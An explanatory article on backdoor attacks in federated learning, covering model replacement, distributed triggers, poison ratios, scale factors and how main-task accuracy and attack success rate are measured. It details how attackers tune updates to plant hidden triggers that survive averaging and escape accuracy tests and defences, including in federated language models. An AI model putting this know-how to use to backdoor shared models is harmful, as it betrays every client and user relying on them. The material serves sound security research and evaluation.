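# Measuring backdoor attacks in federated learning: main-task accuracy, attack success rate and stealth

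## Federated learning and how a backdoor gets in

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a server, which combines the changes from all clients into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), at Google, introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, where the text people type and the photos they take are good training material but include passwords and private messages that nobody should have to upload. According to the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), Google later used federated learning in its Gboard keyboard and Apple used it in its QuickType keyboard. The survey also lists proposed uses in medicine,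 drug discovery and insurance.

Federated learning lets strangers contribute to a model that everyone then uses. An attacker who controls a client can plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. Researchers judge such attacks by two percentages. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the shared model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of test inputs carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's label, excluding inputs that truly belong to that label.

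### One training round

Training proceeds in rounds. The server picks a random sample of the available clients and sends them the current shared model. Each selected client trains that model on its private data for one or more passes, adjusting the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) after every small batch of examples. It then subtracts the parameters it received from the parameters it ended up with and sends the server only the difference, called its update. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the shared model, and starts the next round. For training on phones, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* gives typical figures of 50 to 5,000 devices per round, out of a population of a million or more, and 500 to 10,000 rounds before the model stops improving. Federations of organisations such as hospitals typically have 2 to 100 clients.

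Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) write the averaging step in *DBA*, the paper that introduced distributed backdoor attacks, in a form equivalent to this:

G' = G + (η/n) Σ (L_i − G)

G is the shared model's parameters at the start of the round, and G' is its parameters at the end. n is the number of clients selected in the round. L_i is client i's model after local training, so L_i − G is the client's update, and Σ adds up the n updates. The server's learning rate, η, sets how far the shared model moves towards the average of the local models. It moves all the way if η is 1 and a tenth of the way if η is 0.1.

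Suppose that one parameter starts at 2.0 and ten clients take part. Nine honest clients finish at 2.1 and a malicious one at 3.0. With η at 1, the new value is 2.19, whereas ten honest clients would have produced 2.10. The malicious client shifted the result by only 0.09, and this dilution is the attacker's basic difficulty. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) observed in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that averaging cancels most of a backdoored update and that the shared model soon loses the rest. Attackers therefore contribute in many rounds, or multiply their updates before sending them.

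Values of η from different papers can be compared only alongside n, because the formula weights each update by η/n. In the version that Bagdasaryan and colleagues use, n counts all clients in the federation, selected or not. Their image experiments have 100 clients, 10 selected per round and η equal to 1, so each update has weight 1/100. Xie and colleagues give each update the same weight on the same image collection, CIFAR-10, but with n equal to 10 and η equal to 0.1.

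Plain averaging is called FedAvg, and usage of this term varies too. McMahan and colleagues weighted each client by its number of examples. Much of the backdoor literature weights clients equally, because a malicious client could otherwise gain influence by overstating the size of its dataset. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences, reports both versions in published evaluations of the FedAvg baseline.

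### Why clients' data differ, and how experiments imitate it

No client's data are a fair sample of the whole, and some clients have more data than others. For example, one person photographs dogs while another photographs receipts, and some people type all day while others hardly type at all. Researchers call such data non-IID, meaning that they are not independent draws from one common distribution.

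Most experiments start from a single public dataset and must create these differences artificially. They usually use the Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of proportions that add up to one. In *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019) drew a random mix of the ten CIFAR-10 classes for each client, then gave the client 500 images in those proportions. A parameter α controls the skew, which ranges from one class per client as α approaches zero to the same mix for every client as α grows very large.

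Uneven data across clients can greatly reduce accuracy even without an attacker. In the most uneven settings tested, plain FedAvg reached 30.1% accuracy with no attacker present, compared with 86.0% for training on the pooled data. A modified server step that carries over momentum from earlier rounds raised accuracy to 76.9%. Low main-task accuracy under attack can therefore be attributed to the attack only after comparison with an unattacked run on the same data split.

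The value of α does not fully describe the split, either. *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* (2023) divides each class's images among the clients in random shares, so clients can end up with very different totals, whereas Hsu and colleagues gave every client 500 images. There is also no agreed scale for what counts as skewed. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) treats 0.5 as severe; Dao and colleagues list backdoor papers that use 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9; and Xie and colleagues went down to 0.01 for one dataset. Some data come with a natural division, so no α has to be chosen. Dao and colleagues include handwritten characters grouped by writer, which yields 3,550 clients, and Reddit posts grouped by user.

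Honest clients with unusual data send unusual updates, and federated learning is meant to learn from such clients. A server that rejected every unusual update would defeat that purpose, so an attacker has some room to pass off a backdoored update as an honest but unusual one.

### Backdoor, trigger and target label

The standard example of a backdoor predates the work on federated learning. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a classifier for American road signs that recognised ordinary stop signs correctly but classified a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed limit sign. The sticker is the trigger and "speed limit" is the target label. They planted the backdoor by adding pictures of stickered stop signs, labelled as speed limit signs, to the training data. Accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than one percentage point. A buyer who tested the classifier on a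 private set of photographs would have accepted it, because none of the photographs would show the sticker.

In federated learning, a malicious client plants a backdoor by adding a trigger and the attacker's label to some of its own private data, which nobody else can inspect. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in their survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, express the aim as minimising the sum of the error on ordinary examples with their true labels and the error on triggered examples with the attacker's label. In practice, each training batch mixes the two kinds of example, and the poison ratio is the share of the batch that carries the trigger and the attacker's label.

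A trigger can be a feature that an image already has. Bagdasaryan and colleagues made a model classify green cars as birds, using unaltered photographs of green cars. They call this a semantic backdoor, as opposed to one triggered by a pixel pattern that someone has to add to the image. Semantic triggers are harder to measure because suitable test images are scarce. CIFAR-10, for example, contains only 30 green cars.

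A backdoor attacker needs the model to stay accurate, because people only deploy models that perform well. In a Byzantine attack, by contrast, participants send arbitrary or harmful updates to stop training from converging, and anyone with a test set can see the resulting poor accuracy. Gu and colleagues draw the same contrast with an earlier attack on collaborative training by Shen and colleagues. That attack made the model misclassify a chosen class 99% of the time, so a validation set would expose it.

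### What the attacker controls

Evaluations assume a threat model, which specifies what the attacker can do. The usual starting point is still the threat model in Bagdasaryan and colleagues, where the attacker fully controls one or several clients, for instance through malware on phones. The attacker can choose these clients' training data and how they train (number of passes, learning rate, objective), can directly edit the parameters they send, and can change tactics from round to round. The attacker cannot change the server's aggregation rule or the honest clients' training, or choose which clients take part, so a compromised phone participates only when the server samples it.

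Papers differ more on how much the attacker knows. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume the attacker knows which anomaly detector the server runs, following the old cryptographic principle that security should not depend on keeping the design secret. Dao and colleagues assume the attacker knows neither the aggregation rule nor anything about the other clients. A defence that holds in the second setting may fail in the first.

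Dao and colleagues also assume an honest server that can read every update but has no clean data of its own for checking the model. Their attacker controls 10% of the clients, and these clients may collude. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, 10 of the 100 clients are malicious, and the server samples 10 clients per round. Each round therefore includes one malicious update on average, though about a third of rounds include none.

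### The distributed backdoor attack

An attacker who controls several clients can give them all the same trigger. In the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), proposed by Xie and colleagues, each malicious client instead trains on a different piece of one trigger and never on the whole.

Their experiment uses MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The complete trigger is four white bars in the top-left corner of the image, each 4 pixels wide and 1 pixel high, with 2-pixel gaps between them. In the sketch below, the numbers show which of the four malicious clients holds each bar, and the dots are untouched pixels.

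```
1111..2222
..........
..........
3333..4444
```

Each of the four clients draws its own bar on 20 of the 64 images in every training batch and labels those images "2". The other 44 images keep their true labels. The server then averages the clients' updates as usual. At test time, the experimenter puts all four bars, which cover 16 of the 784 pixels, on images of digits other than 2 and counts how many the model classifies as 2. In one example from Xie and colleagues, the model classifies a handwritten 4 correctly with any single bar, but as a 2 with all four.

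The federation has 100 clients, with a Dirichlet split at α = 0.5, and 10 take part in each round. In the multi-round version of the attack, Xie and colleagues used forced participation, placing all four malicious clients in every round and filling the other six places with randomly chosen honest clients. Under random participation, where the server samples malicious clients like any others, all four would be selected together about once in 18,700 rounds. Forced participation makes the effect quick to observe and removes chance from the selection of malicious clients, but no real attacker could count on such a schedule.

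Xie and colleagues reported that dividing the trigger among several attackers worked better than giving the complete trigger to one attacker. However, in *SoK*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) attribute most of that advantage to the additional attackers.

### Two meanings of "distributed"

Xie and colleagues call the attack with an undivided trigger "centralized" and their own attack "distributed". Both run in a federation with a central server. The terms describe how the attacker divides the malicious work, and Lian and colleagues warn against confusing this with the structure of the network.

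Some networks have no server. In peer-to-peer learning, which *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* treats as a separate setting, each client exchanges parameters with a few neighbours and averages its model with theirs. The clients' models gradually become more similar, but each client still has its own, so there is no single shared model on which to measure accuracy or attack success. Either kind of attack can take place with or without a server, so it is clearest to call an attack "distributed" when the malicious work is divided and a network "decentralised" when it has no server.

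### Secure aggregation

Updates can reveal private information even when the data stays on the user's device. A keyboard model commonly has parameters for individual words, and training changes these only for words the user typed, so anyone who reads the update can list those words. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) addressed this in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, pointing out that the server needs only the sum of the updates.

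Their protocol hides each update with random numbers, called masks, that cancel in the total. Take three clients whose updates, for one parameter, are 5, 3 and 4. The first and second secretly agree on the number 7, the first and third on 2, and the second and third on 6. In each pair, one client adds the number and the other subtracts it. The first client sends 5 + 7 + 2 = 14, the second sends 3 − 7 + 6 = 2, and the third sends 4 − 2 − 6 = −4. The server adds these up and gets 12, the correct sum, without seeing any individual update. The real protocol uses arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit, so that each masked number looks completely random. If up to a third of the clients drop out, the remaining clients can help the server remove the leftover masks.

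Bonawitz and colleagues designed secure aggregation to protect clients from a prying server, and assumed that the clients follow the protocol honestly. It protects malicious clients too. Bagdasaryan and colleagues stress that the server cannot tell whether a sum includes a backdoored update or who sent it. Most server-side filters inspect updates one at a time, so they have nothing to inspect. *SAFELearning* (2021) tries to make backdoors detectable despite the masks, but most evaluations, including that of Dao and colleagues, assume that the server can read every update unmasked. Which published defences could run on a deployed system therefore depends on whether its server can read individual updates.

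## Why one number is not enough

A server that cannot read individual updates can still test the shared model they produce. The tests need to include both ordinary and triggered inputs, because a backdoored model behaves normally on ordinary inputs, and a ruined model can reach a perfect attack success rate on triggered ones.

### The two definitions

Let f be the shared model, x a test input, y its true label and t the attacker's target label. The two measures are:

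main-task accuracy = P( f(x) = y )

attack success rate = P( f(x with trigger) = t, given y ≠ t )

P is the probability for an input drawn at random from the kind of data the model will be used on. Evaluators estimate it from a test set, and *Badfu* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) expresses both measures as counts of test images.

The condition y ≠ t excludes images whose true label is t. In the MNIST experiment of Xie and colleagues, the target is the digit 2, and a triggered 2 that the model classifies as a 2 is not evidence of a backdoor. But the definition does not compare the model's output with its output on the same image without the trigger, so an image that the model would have misclassified as t anyway still counts as a success for the attacker.

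### What "BA" stands for

The abbreviation BA refers to main-task accuracy in some papers and attack success rate in others. In *IBD-PSC* (2024), on detecting triggered inputs, it means benign accuracy. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (2025), which introduced the defence AlignIns, it means backdoor attack accuracy. *STAIN-FL* (2026), on an attack against video anomaly detection, also uses BA for the attacker's success.

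Spelling out "BA" does not always make its meaning clear. *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* (2025) defines "backdoor accuracy" as the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their true labels, so a high value is good for the defender. Depending on the paper's definition, a BA of 93% could therefore describe a model that does well on ordinary images, one that is thoroughly backdoored, or one that ignores the trigger.

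The AlignIns paper uses "robustness accuracy" for the share of triggered images that the model labels correctly. This share and the attack success rate need not add up to 100%, because the model can also give a triggered image a wrong label other than the target label t. In one CIFAR-10 setting with plain averaging, the model gave 51.56% of triggered images the target label, 45.79% their true label, and the remaining 2.65% another wrong label.

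### Four kinds of model

Suppose a classifier has ten classes and the test set has 1,000 images from each. The accuracy test uses all 10,000 images. The attack test adds the trigger to the 9,000 that do not belong to class t. Four invented models might score as follows.

| Model | Correct, of 10,000 ordinary images | Main-task accuracy | Labelled t, of 9,000 triggered images | Attack success rate |
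|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 9,200 | 92.0% | 80 | 0.9% |
| Backdoored | 9,150 | 91.5% | 8,550 | 95.0% |
| Collapsed, always answers t | 1,000 | 10.0% | 9,000 | 100.0% |
| Collapsed, always answers one other label | 1,000 | 10.0% | 0 | 0.0% |

**High accuracy, low attack success.** The trigger has no effect on the clean model's predictions. The model still labels 80 triggered images t, assuming its 8% of errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong labels. The condition y ≠ t keeps correct predictions of t from counting as attacks. If the evaluator had included the 1,000 images of class t, the 920 that the model labels correctly would have counted, and a clean model would appear to have an attack success rate of 10%.

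A defender hopes for high main-task accuracy and a low attack success rate. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) reports average accuracy of 94.84% and attack success of 1.51% for its defence, FedMAST, against six attacks. But a low attack success rate only covers the trigger that the evaluator tried, and a model that ignores one sticker may still respond to another.

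**High accuracy, high attack success.** The backdoored model gets only 50 fewer ordinary images right than the clean one, a drop of half a percentage point. *STAIN-FL* reports that accuracy naturally fluctuates by 2 to 3 points when clients' data are uneven, so nobody would notice this drop.

A comparison in *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2025) shows that an accuracy test can miss a backdoor. With 20% of clients malicious, MNIST models trained under six aggregation rules all reached an accuracy of 0.99, but the backdoor's success rate was 0.98 under plain averaging and at most 0.01 under the other five rules. An accuracy test would have caught sign flipping, a Byzantine attack in which malicious clients reverse the direction of their updates, because it cut accuracy to 0.10 under plain averaging in the same comparison.

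Xie and colleagues produced a model with low accuracy and high attack success when they varied the poison ratio. Their malicious clients trained on batches of 64 images and multiplied their updates by 100 before sending them. When all 64 images carried a trigger and the false label 2, the MNIST model ended up predicting 2 for any input. Attack success stayed at 100% in the following rounds. Accuracy stayed at about 10%, because roughly a tenth of the test digits are 2s.

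The model contains no backdoor in any useful sense, because the trigger makes no difference to its answers, and nobody would deploy it. Ranked by attack success alone, this would still be the best attack in the experiment. Fully poisoned batches also ruined the models for CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes), but honest training restored those models to normal accuracy after 90 and 40 rounds respectively.

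Nguyen and colleagues note that most attacks count as successful only if the model has both high main-task accuracy and significant attack success. Lian and colleagues ask evaluators to report main-task accuracy at every point in training for which they report attack success, so that readers can rule out a collapse in accuracy.

**Low accuracy, low attack success.** The last row of the table shows how a low attack success rate can mislead anyone evaluating a defence. A model that always outputs some label other than t has an attack success rate of zero, lower than the clean model's. A server could achieve this by rejecting every update, so the model never learns. Evaluators can catch this only by reporting accuracy as well. In the AlignIns paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, for example, a defence called RLR reduced average attack success from 61.68% under plain averaging to 2.89%, but it also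 reduced main-task accuracy from 89.47% to 79.16%.

A model that guesses at random among ten labels scores about 10% on both main-task accuracy and attack success rate. The federated unlearning paper uses roughly this attack success rate as its goal for removing a backdoor. That standard is lenient, because the clean model in the table labels only 0.9% of triggered images t, and a model at 10% would give the attacker's answer about eleven times as often. An unattacked model trained on the same data is a better reference than random guessing.

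Combining accuracy and attack success into one score also hides differences between models. *MARS* (2025), a paper on a backdoor defence, reports accuracy, attack success and two detection rates separately, then adds a score that combines all four. A simpler score, the average of accuracy and 100% minus attack success, shows the problem. It gives 55% both to a useful model with a dangerous backdoor (90% accuracy, 80% attack success) and to a useless model on which the attack never succeeds (10% accuracy, 0% attack success).

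### What the attacker and the defender want

The two measures correspond to two parts of the attacker's own training objective. Xie and colleagues write it, in slightly different notation, as choosing the malicious client's parameters to maximise

Σ P[ G'(x with trigger) = t ] + Σ P[ G'(x) = y ]

G' is the next shared model. The first sum runs over the examples that the client has poisoned, and the second runs over the rest of its data. The client cannot compute G' because it also depends on the other clients' updates, so it trains its own copy of the model instead. It also replaces the probabilities with cross-entropy, a standard training loss that falls as the model gives more probability to the supplied label.

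The poison ratio sets the balance between the two sums. In the standard MNIST attack, 20 images in each batch of 64 belong to the first sum and 44 to the second. With no poisoned images, the first sum is empty and the client trains like an honest one. With 64, the second sum is empty, so training no longer rewards the client's model for recognising ordinary digits, and the model can minimise the first sum by answering 2 every time. This explains the collapsed MNIST model.

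The defender has two corresponding aims. *RAB²-DEF* (2024), another defence paper, defines the best defence as the one with the highest accuracy on the original task and the lowest on the backdoor task. The AlignIns paper adds high robustness accuracy, because a defender wants the model to classify a stickered stop sign as a stop sign and would gain little if the model classified it as a yield sign instead.

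The attacker and the defender both need the model to be accurate on ordinary inputs, but they want opposite results on inputs that contain the trigger. High main-task accuracy therefore does not show which of them has succeeded.

### Whether the two numbers must conflict

Main-task accuracy and attack success rate need not conflict in principle, because they are measured on different inputs. A model that outputs the attacker's target label t when the trigger is present, and the correct label otherwise, scores 100% on both measures as long as no ordinary test image contains the trigger.

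Main-task accuracy limits attack success only slightly, even when some ordinary inputs contain the trigger. Let q be the share of ordinary inputs that contain the trigger and have a true label other than the attacker's target label t, and let s be the share of those that the model labels t. The model mislabels at least q × s of all ordinary inputs, so its accuracy is at most 1 − q × s. For an artificial pixel pattern, q is practically zero. For the green cars that Bagdasaryan and colleagues used as a trigger, q is 30 out of the 60,000 images in CIFAR-10. Misclassifying all 30 would lower accuracy over the whole collection by 0.05 percentage points.

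It remains to ask whether a model can learn such a rule from data. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, prove that it can when the model has room to spare. One of their examples is a spam filter, and a simplified version shows the mechanism. Suppose the filter calculates

score = 2a − b + wc

and marks an email as spam if the score is above zero. Here a counts suspicious links, b counts words from earlier correspondence, and c counts a special character that never occurs in ordinary email. Since c is always zero in ordinary email, the weight w has no effect on accuracy, whatever its value. An attacker who adds spam containing the character to the training data, labelled "not spam", pushes w down. If w reaches −100, an email with three suspicious links and one familiar word scores 5 without the character and −95 with it. The filter works as before on everyone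 else's email and lets the attacker's through.

Manoj and Blum call this "learning two classifiers in one". They measure the spare room by memorization capacity, the largest number of separate groups of inputs outside the ordinary data to which the model could attach any combination of labels while still classifying ordinary data correctly. In the spam filter, the unused character provides the room. When there is room, poisoned examples can be a vanishingly small share of the training set, provided there are enough of them in absolute terms. When memorization capacity is zero, a backdoor of this kind cannot succeed. For instance, if the character also occurred in ordinary email and helped to identify spam, changing w would reduce accuracy.

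Their proofs cover two-class problems and a learner that minimises errors on one pooled training set, not the averaging of updates from many clients. They therefore show that the two aims are compatible, but not how easily a federated attacker can achieve both.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications, then tests it on applications it has held back. The company has built in a backdoor that approves any loan if the applicant changes a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The bank's test will not reveal the backdoor, because applications with exactly those details are too rare to turn up in the sample.

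In general, no accuracy figure can rule out a backdoor, however high it is and however many test images it comes from. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to add a backdoor to any classifier using digital signatures, the cryptographic method for proving who wrote a message. Only someone with the secret key can produce an input that activates the backdoor. Without the key, it is computationally infeasible to find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ, so their accuracy is practically identical. This rests on the standard assumption that nobody can forge the signatures. It also requires control of the whole of training, which a malicious client in federated learning does not have.

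Ordinary experiments also find main-task accuracy and attack success rate high together. *IBD-PSC* lists seven attacks on CIFAR-10 models trained without federation, with accuracy between 92.9% and 94.8% and attack success of at least 96.6%. In the federated CIFAR-10 experiments of Lian and colleagues, four attackers using the complete trigger produced a model with 85.7% accuracy and 87.0% attack success. With the trigger split among them, the figures were 85.9% and 86.4%. When the two numbers differ widely in federated learning, the cause is usually the attack's settings, especially how much of each batch the attacker poisons and how much it scales its updates.

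## How attack settings trade accuracy against attack success

A model uses the same parameters for ordinary and triggered inputs. A malicious client has to change those parameters enough for the backdoor to survive averaging with other clients' updates, but this change can also lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. The size of the loss depends on how the client trains and how much it amplifies its update.

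The number of malicious clients matters much less. In *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2025), main-task accuracy hardly changed as the share of malicious clients rose from 10% to 48% when they only poisoned their training data. When they manipulated their updates to ruin the model, accuracy fell by 15% to 35% over the same range.

### Model replacement

An ordinary malicious update counts for no more than an honest one. Bagdasaryan and colleagues worked out how much a client would have to multiply its update to overcome the averaging, and called the method model replacement. Suppose the attacker has trained a backdoored model X and wants the next shared model to equal it. Putting X in place of G' in the averaging formula and solving for L_m, the model that the malicious client must submit, gives

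L_m = G + (n/η)(X − G) − Σ_honest (L_i − G)

The attacker cannot compute the last term because it never sees the honest clients' updates. Once the shared model has nearly converged, however, those updates point in different directions and largely cancel, so the attacker can leave the term out. This leaves the attacker's own update, X − G, multiplied by the scale factor γ = n/η.

An attacker may also use some other value of γ. The next shared model is then

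G' = G + (γη/n)(X − G) + (η/n) Σ_honest (L_i − G)

The malicious update therefore has weight γη/n. At a weight of 1, the shared model moves to X, apart from the small contribution from honest updates. Below 1 it stops short of X, and above 1 it overshoots.

In the single-shot experiments of Xie and colleagues, where each malicious client injects its update once, n is 10, η is 0.1 and γ is 100. The malicious update's weight is therefore 100 × 0.1 / 10 = 1, so the shared model nearly becomes the attacker's. Their paper inverts the ratio, giving γ = η/N and crediting it to Bagdasaryan and colleagues, whose formula is n/η. As printed, the formula would give a factor far below 1 and shrink the malicious update.

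The earlier example, now with η at 0.1, shows the effect. Ten clients train a parameter that starts at 2.0. Honest clients finish at 2.1, and a malicious client finishes at 3.0.

| Malicious clients in the round | Scale factor γ | Total malicious weight | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (no scaling) | 0.01 | 2.019 |
| 1 | 40 | 0.4 | 2.409 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 3.009 |
| 4 | 100 | 4 | 6.006 |

With γ at 100, a single malicious client submits the value 102, which moves the shared model almost exactly to that client's trained value of 3.0. If four such clients submit in the same round, each has weight 1 and their updates add up, so the parameter moves four times as far as needed, to 6.006. No client has trained a model with that value, so there is no reason to expect it to be accurate on ordinary or triggered inputs.

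In a distributed attack, the four updates differ because each client trains on its own piece of the trigger. They still have much in common, including the push towards the same target label, and adding them together makes the common part four times as large. When Xie and colleagues had all the attackers submit scaled updates in one round, the attack performed poorly on every dataset and the shared model failed at its main task. Bagdasaryan and colleagues avoided this by dividing the update among the malicious clients in a round, so that the parts added up to a single X.

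Attack success alone may not reveal a collapse in main-task accuracy. Dao and colleagues also tested scaled attacks in which all malicious clients took part in one round, and they report an average attack success rate of 99.4% on CIFAR-10 under plain averaging. They don't report the attacked models' main-task accuracy alongside that figure, so a reader cannot rule out a collapse.

### What model replacement achieved in 2018

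Bagdasaryan and colleagues compared model replacement, in which malicious clients scale their updates, with a baseline in which they poisoned their data and submitted their updates unscaled. On CIFAR-10, one scaled update from one client immediately raised attack success to almost 100% without affecting main-task accuracy. Attack success then gradually declined. The baseline failed to plant a backdoor in one round. Over repeated rounds, a model-replacement attacker with 1% of the clients did as well as a baseline attacker with 20%.

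A second experiment trained a model to predict the next word in Reddit posts, with about 80,000 users as clients. The attacker wanted the model to complete a chosen sentence with a chosen word, such as "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". The attack needed eight malicious clients to reach 50% success, averaged over 100 rounds, while the baseline needed 400. (The paper's results section puts the baseline at 2.5% of clients, which would be about 2,000.) A single update could also carry ten such backdoors, each with at least 90% success, and main-task accuracy fell by less than 1%.

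Later experiments showed that attacks can succeed without scaling, although these results suggested it was almost indispensable. The four attackers of Lian and colleagues who reached 87.0% success with the complete trigger on CIFAR-10 did not scale their updates. The server could sample them over a 200-round window, so many small contributions had the same effect as one large one.

The 2018 attack also needed a lot of ordinary data to leave accuracy unchanged when the trigger was a pixel pattern. The attacker needed 20,000 ordinary images to train its model, X. With far fewer, X overfitted and classified most inputs as birds, the target label. The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images, so an average client among 100 would hold only 500.

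The attacker's data matter so much because model replacement removes the benefit of averaging. One client's model is often poor, even if the client is honest. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues ran 100 more rounds on a CIFAR-10 model that was already 91% accurate, 28 of the 100 clients submitted a model with only 10% accuracy at least once. Averaging normally evens out such weaknesses, but model replacement makes the shared model a copy of the attacker's, so it takes on that model's weaknesses along with its backdoor.

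### The scale factor

Xie and colleagues varied the scale factor γ in their distributed attack, injecting the trigger pieces in separate rounds. On CIFAR-10, attack success passed 90% and barely changed once γ exceeded 40 (a weight of 0.4), but larger values still raised the success rate measured 90 rounds later.

The two findings are compatible because the attack success rate measures only how often the model ranks the target label first. Once the model does so for nearly every triggered image, a stronger attack cannot raise the rate much. It can still widen the target label's lead over the other labels, which training by honest clients then takes longer to reverse.

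Main-task accuracy in the attack round fell on all three image datasets as γ increased, most steeply for the most complex networks. On Tiny-ImageNet, it dropped to 2.75% at γ = 110; random guessing among its 200 classes would give 0.5%. A small network that predicted loan status lost no accuracy.

Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of parameters that scaling disrupts. Uneven data probably also contributed. Xie and colleagues divided Tiny-ImageNet among the clients with α at 0.01, compared with 0.5 for MNIST and CIFAR-10, so a typical client would have had images mostly from a handful of classes. At γ = 110, the shared model overshoots a model that such a client trained alone. The experiment changed both the network and the data split, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

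In the word-prediction task, however, Bagdasaryan and colleagues raised γ above n/η without breaking the model's accuracy, probably because X was already close to G. Their attacker trained only on the last word of each sequence. In addition, 94% of the model's parameters belonged to individual words, and a client changes those parameters only for words in its own text. Overshooting X by some margin therefore changed little of what the model uses to predict ordinary sentences.

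The loss of accuracy depends on the size and content of X − G as well as the weight γη/n. In this task, attack success was already high at scale factors below n/η. Smaller factors also produced smaller updates, which matters when a server uses norm clipping, a defence that limits update size.

### The poison ratio

The poison ratio affects accuracy by changing the local model that the attacker trains. As Xie and colleagues raised the number of poisoned images in each batch of 64, starting from one, attack success first rose and then fell, whether measured right after the attack or some rounds later.

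Attack success rises at first because more poisoned examples teach the trigger more thoroughly. Beyond some point, though, too few ordinary images remain in the batch, so the malicious client's own model becomes inaccurate, and scaling passes this inaccuracy to the shared model. Attack success then falls too, probably because the damaged model responds unreliably to triggered images and because honest clients remove much of the backdoor when they retrain the model. The collapsed MNIST model was the exception, as it never recovered.

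Backdoor attacks can succeed at a low poison ratio. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) describes attacks on language models that learn to follow instructions. Attack success exceeded 70% at a poison ratio of 0.02 and levelled off near 95% from a ratio of 0.06, while main-task accuracy declined only marginally.

A second sweep in the same work kept the ratio at 0.1 and varied the share of clients with poisoned data. Attack success rose from below 1% when 10% of clients had poisoned data to above 60% when 40% did, while accuracy again stayed fairly stable. The same ratio can therefore saturate attack success in one set-up and leave it near zero in another.

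Poisoning every example that malicious clients hold does not always ruin a model. Dao and colleagues tested model replacement with this level of poisoning on a next-word predictor and on a classifier that labels tweets as positive or negative. Attack success stayed above 95%, and main-task performance dropped only slightly and temporarily. For the word predictor, the explanation may again be that the backdoor training covered only the last word. Dao and colleagues do not explain why the tweet classifier kept its accuracy.

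### The interval between injections

When malicious clients inject their trigger pieces one after another, the number of rounds between injections also affects the outcome. An interval of zero means the clients send their scaled updates simultaneously, which wrecked the model. If the interval is very long, honest training can erase the early pieces before the last one arrives.

Xie and colleagues found that an intermediate interval worked best for MNIST and the loan data. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, intervals from 1 to 50 rounds gave similar attack success, so the early pieces must have lasted long enough to contribute. Using the same interval for every dataset may therefore show the attack near its best on one and much weaker on another.

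Lian and colleagues reran this kind of attack on CIFAR-10 with γη/n set to 1 and injections in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. In every version they tried, attack success was 90–98% after the last injection, then faded over 100 honest rounds. One attacker who injected four times ended with a success rate within 6.1 percentage points of that of four attackers who injected once each, so much of the remaining backdoor is due to repeated injection.

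### The position of the trigger

The trigger's position in the image determines how much the main task and the backdoor task compete for the same parameters. Xie and colleagues moved their trigger from the top-left corner of MNIST images through the centre to the bottom-right corner. Attack success was high near the corners and low in the middle.

The middle of the image usually contains the digit, so honest clients keep adjusting the parameters that respond to those pixels. The corners are nearly always black, so honest training does little to change how the model responds to a white bar there. A corner trigger is like the special character in the spam filter example, which never occurred in ordinary email.

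Xie and colleagues report that main-task accuracy forty rounds after the attack was 91.57% with the trigger in the top-left corner and 1.45% with it in the centre. These figures are almost certainly attack success rates, because they appear in a passage about how quickly the backdoor fades, and an accuracy of 1.45% would be far below the 10% expected from guessing.

The loan data gave a similar result. A trigger made of features that the clean model hardly used still had an 85.72% success rate after 20 rounds, whereas one made of important features had 0%. The distance between the trigger's pieces also matters, though experiments have found conflicting effects.

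Text follows the same pattern. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors in the word predictor faded sooner when their trigger phrases were common, and suggested that honest clients' text overwrites them. Rarer phrases also required smaller changes to the model. Replacing "is" with the much rarer "tastes" before "delicious" reduced the size of the update needed for high attack success from 53.3 to 26.7.

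### When the attack begins

Most experiments attack a model that has already learned its main task. Xie and colleagues found that a distributed attack from the first round left main-task accuracy low and slow to converge, so in their multi-round experiments they began the attack at round 10 for MNIST, round 20 for Tiny-ImageNet and round 200 for CIFAR-10.

The paper does not explain the low accuracy, but forced participation probably made it worse. Four of the ten clients in every round were malicious, so a large part of each average came from training on false labels while the model was still learning to recognise ordinary images. A converged model can already recognise them, so the honest clients only need to maintain that ability.

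A backdoor injected early in training through a single scaled update may not last. Bagdasaryan and colleagues injected a word-prediction backdoor at different points in 10,000 rounds of training. Backdoors from the very early rounds quickly lost their effect, but those injected after round 1,000 tended to last.

Model replacement works less well early in training because its derivation assumes that the honest clients' updates sum to nearly zero. Early on, these clients are all learning the same common patterns, such as frequent words, so their updates point in similar directions and add up to a large change. Honest updates also remain large in the following rounds and overwrite the backdoor. Later in training, the updates mostly reflect each client's peculiarities and cancel out.

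Results from converged models are weak evidence of how an attack performs when the attacker is present from the start. Dao and colleagues, for example, trained their CIFAR-10 model for 2,000 rounds before the attack began.

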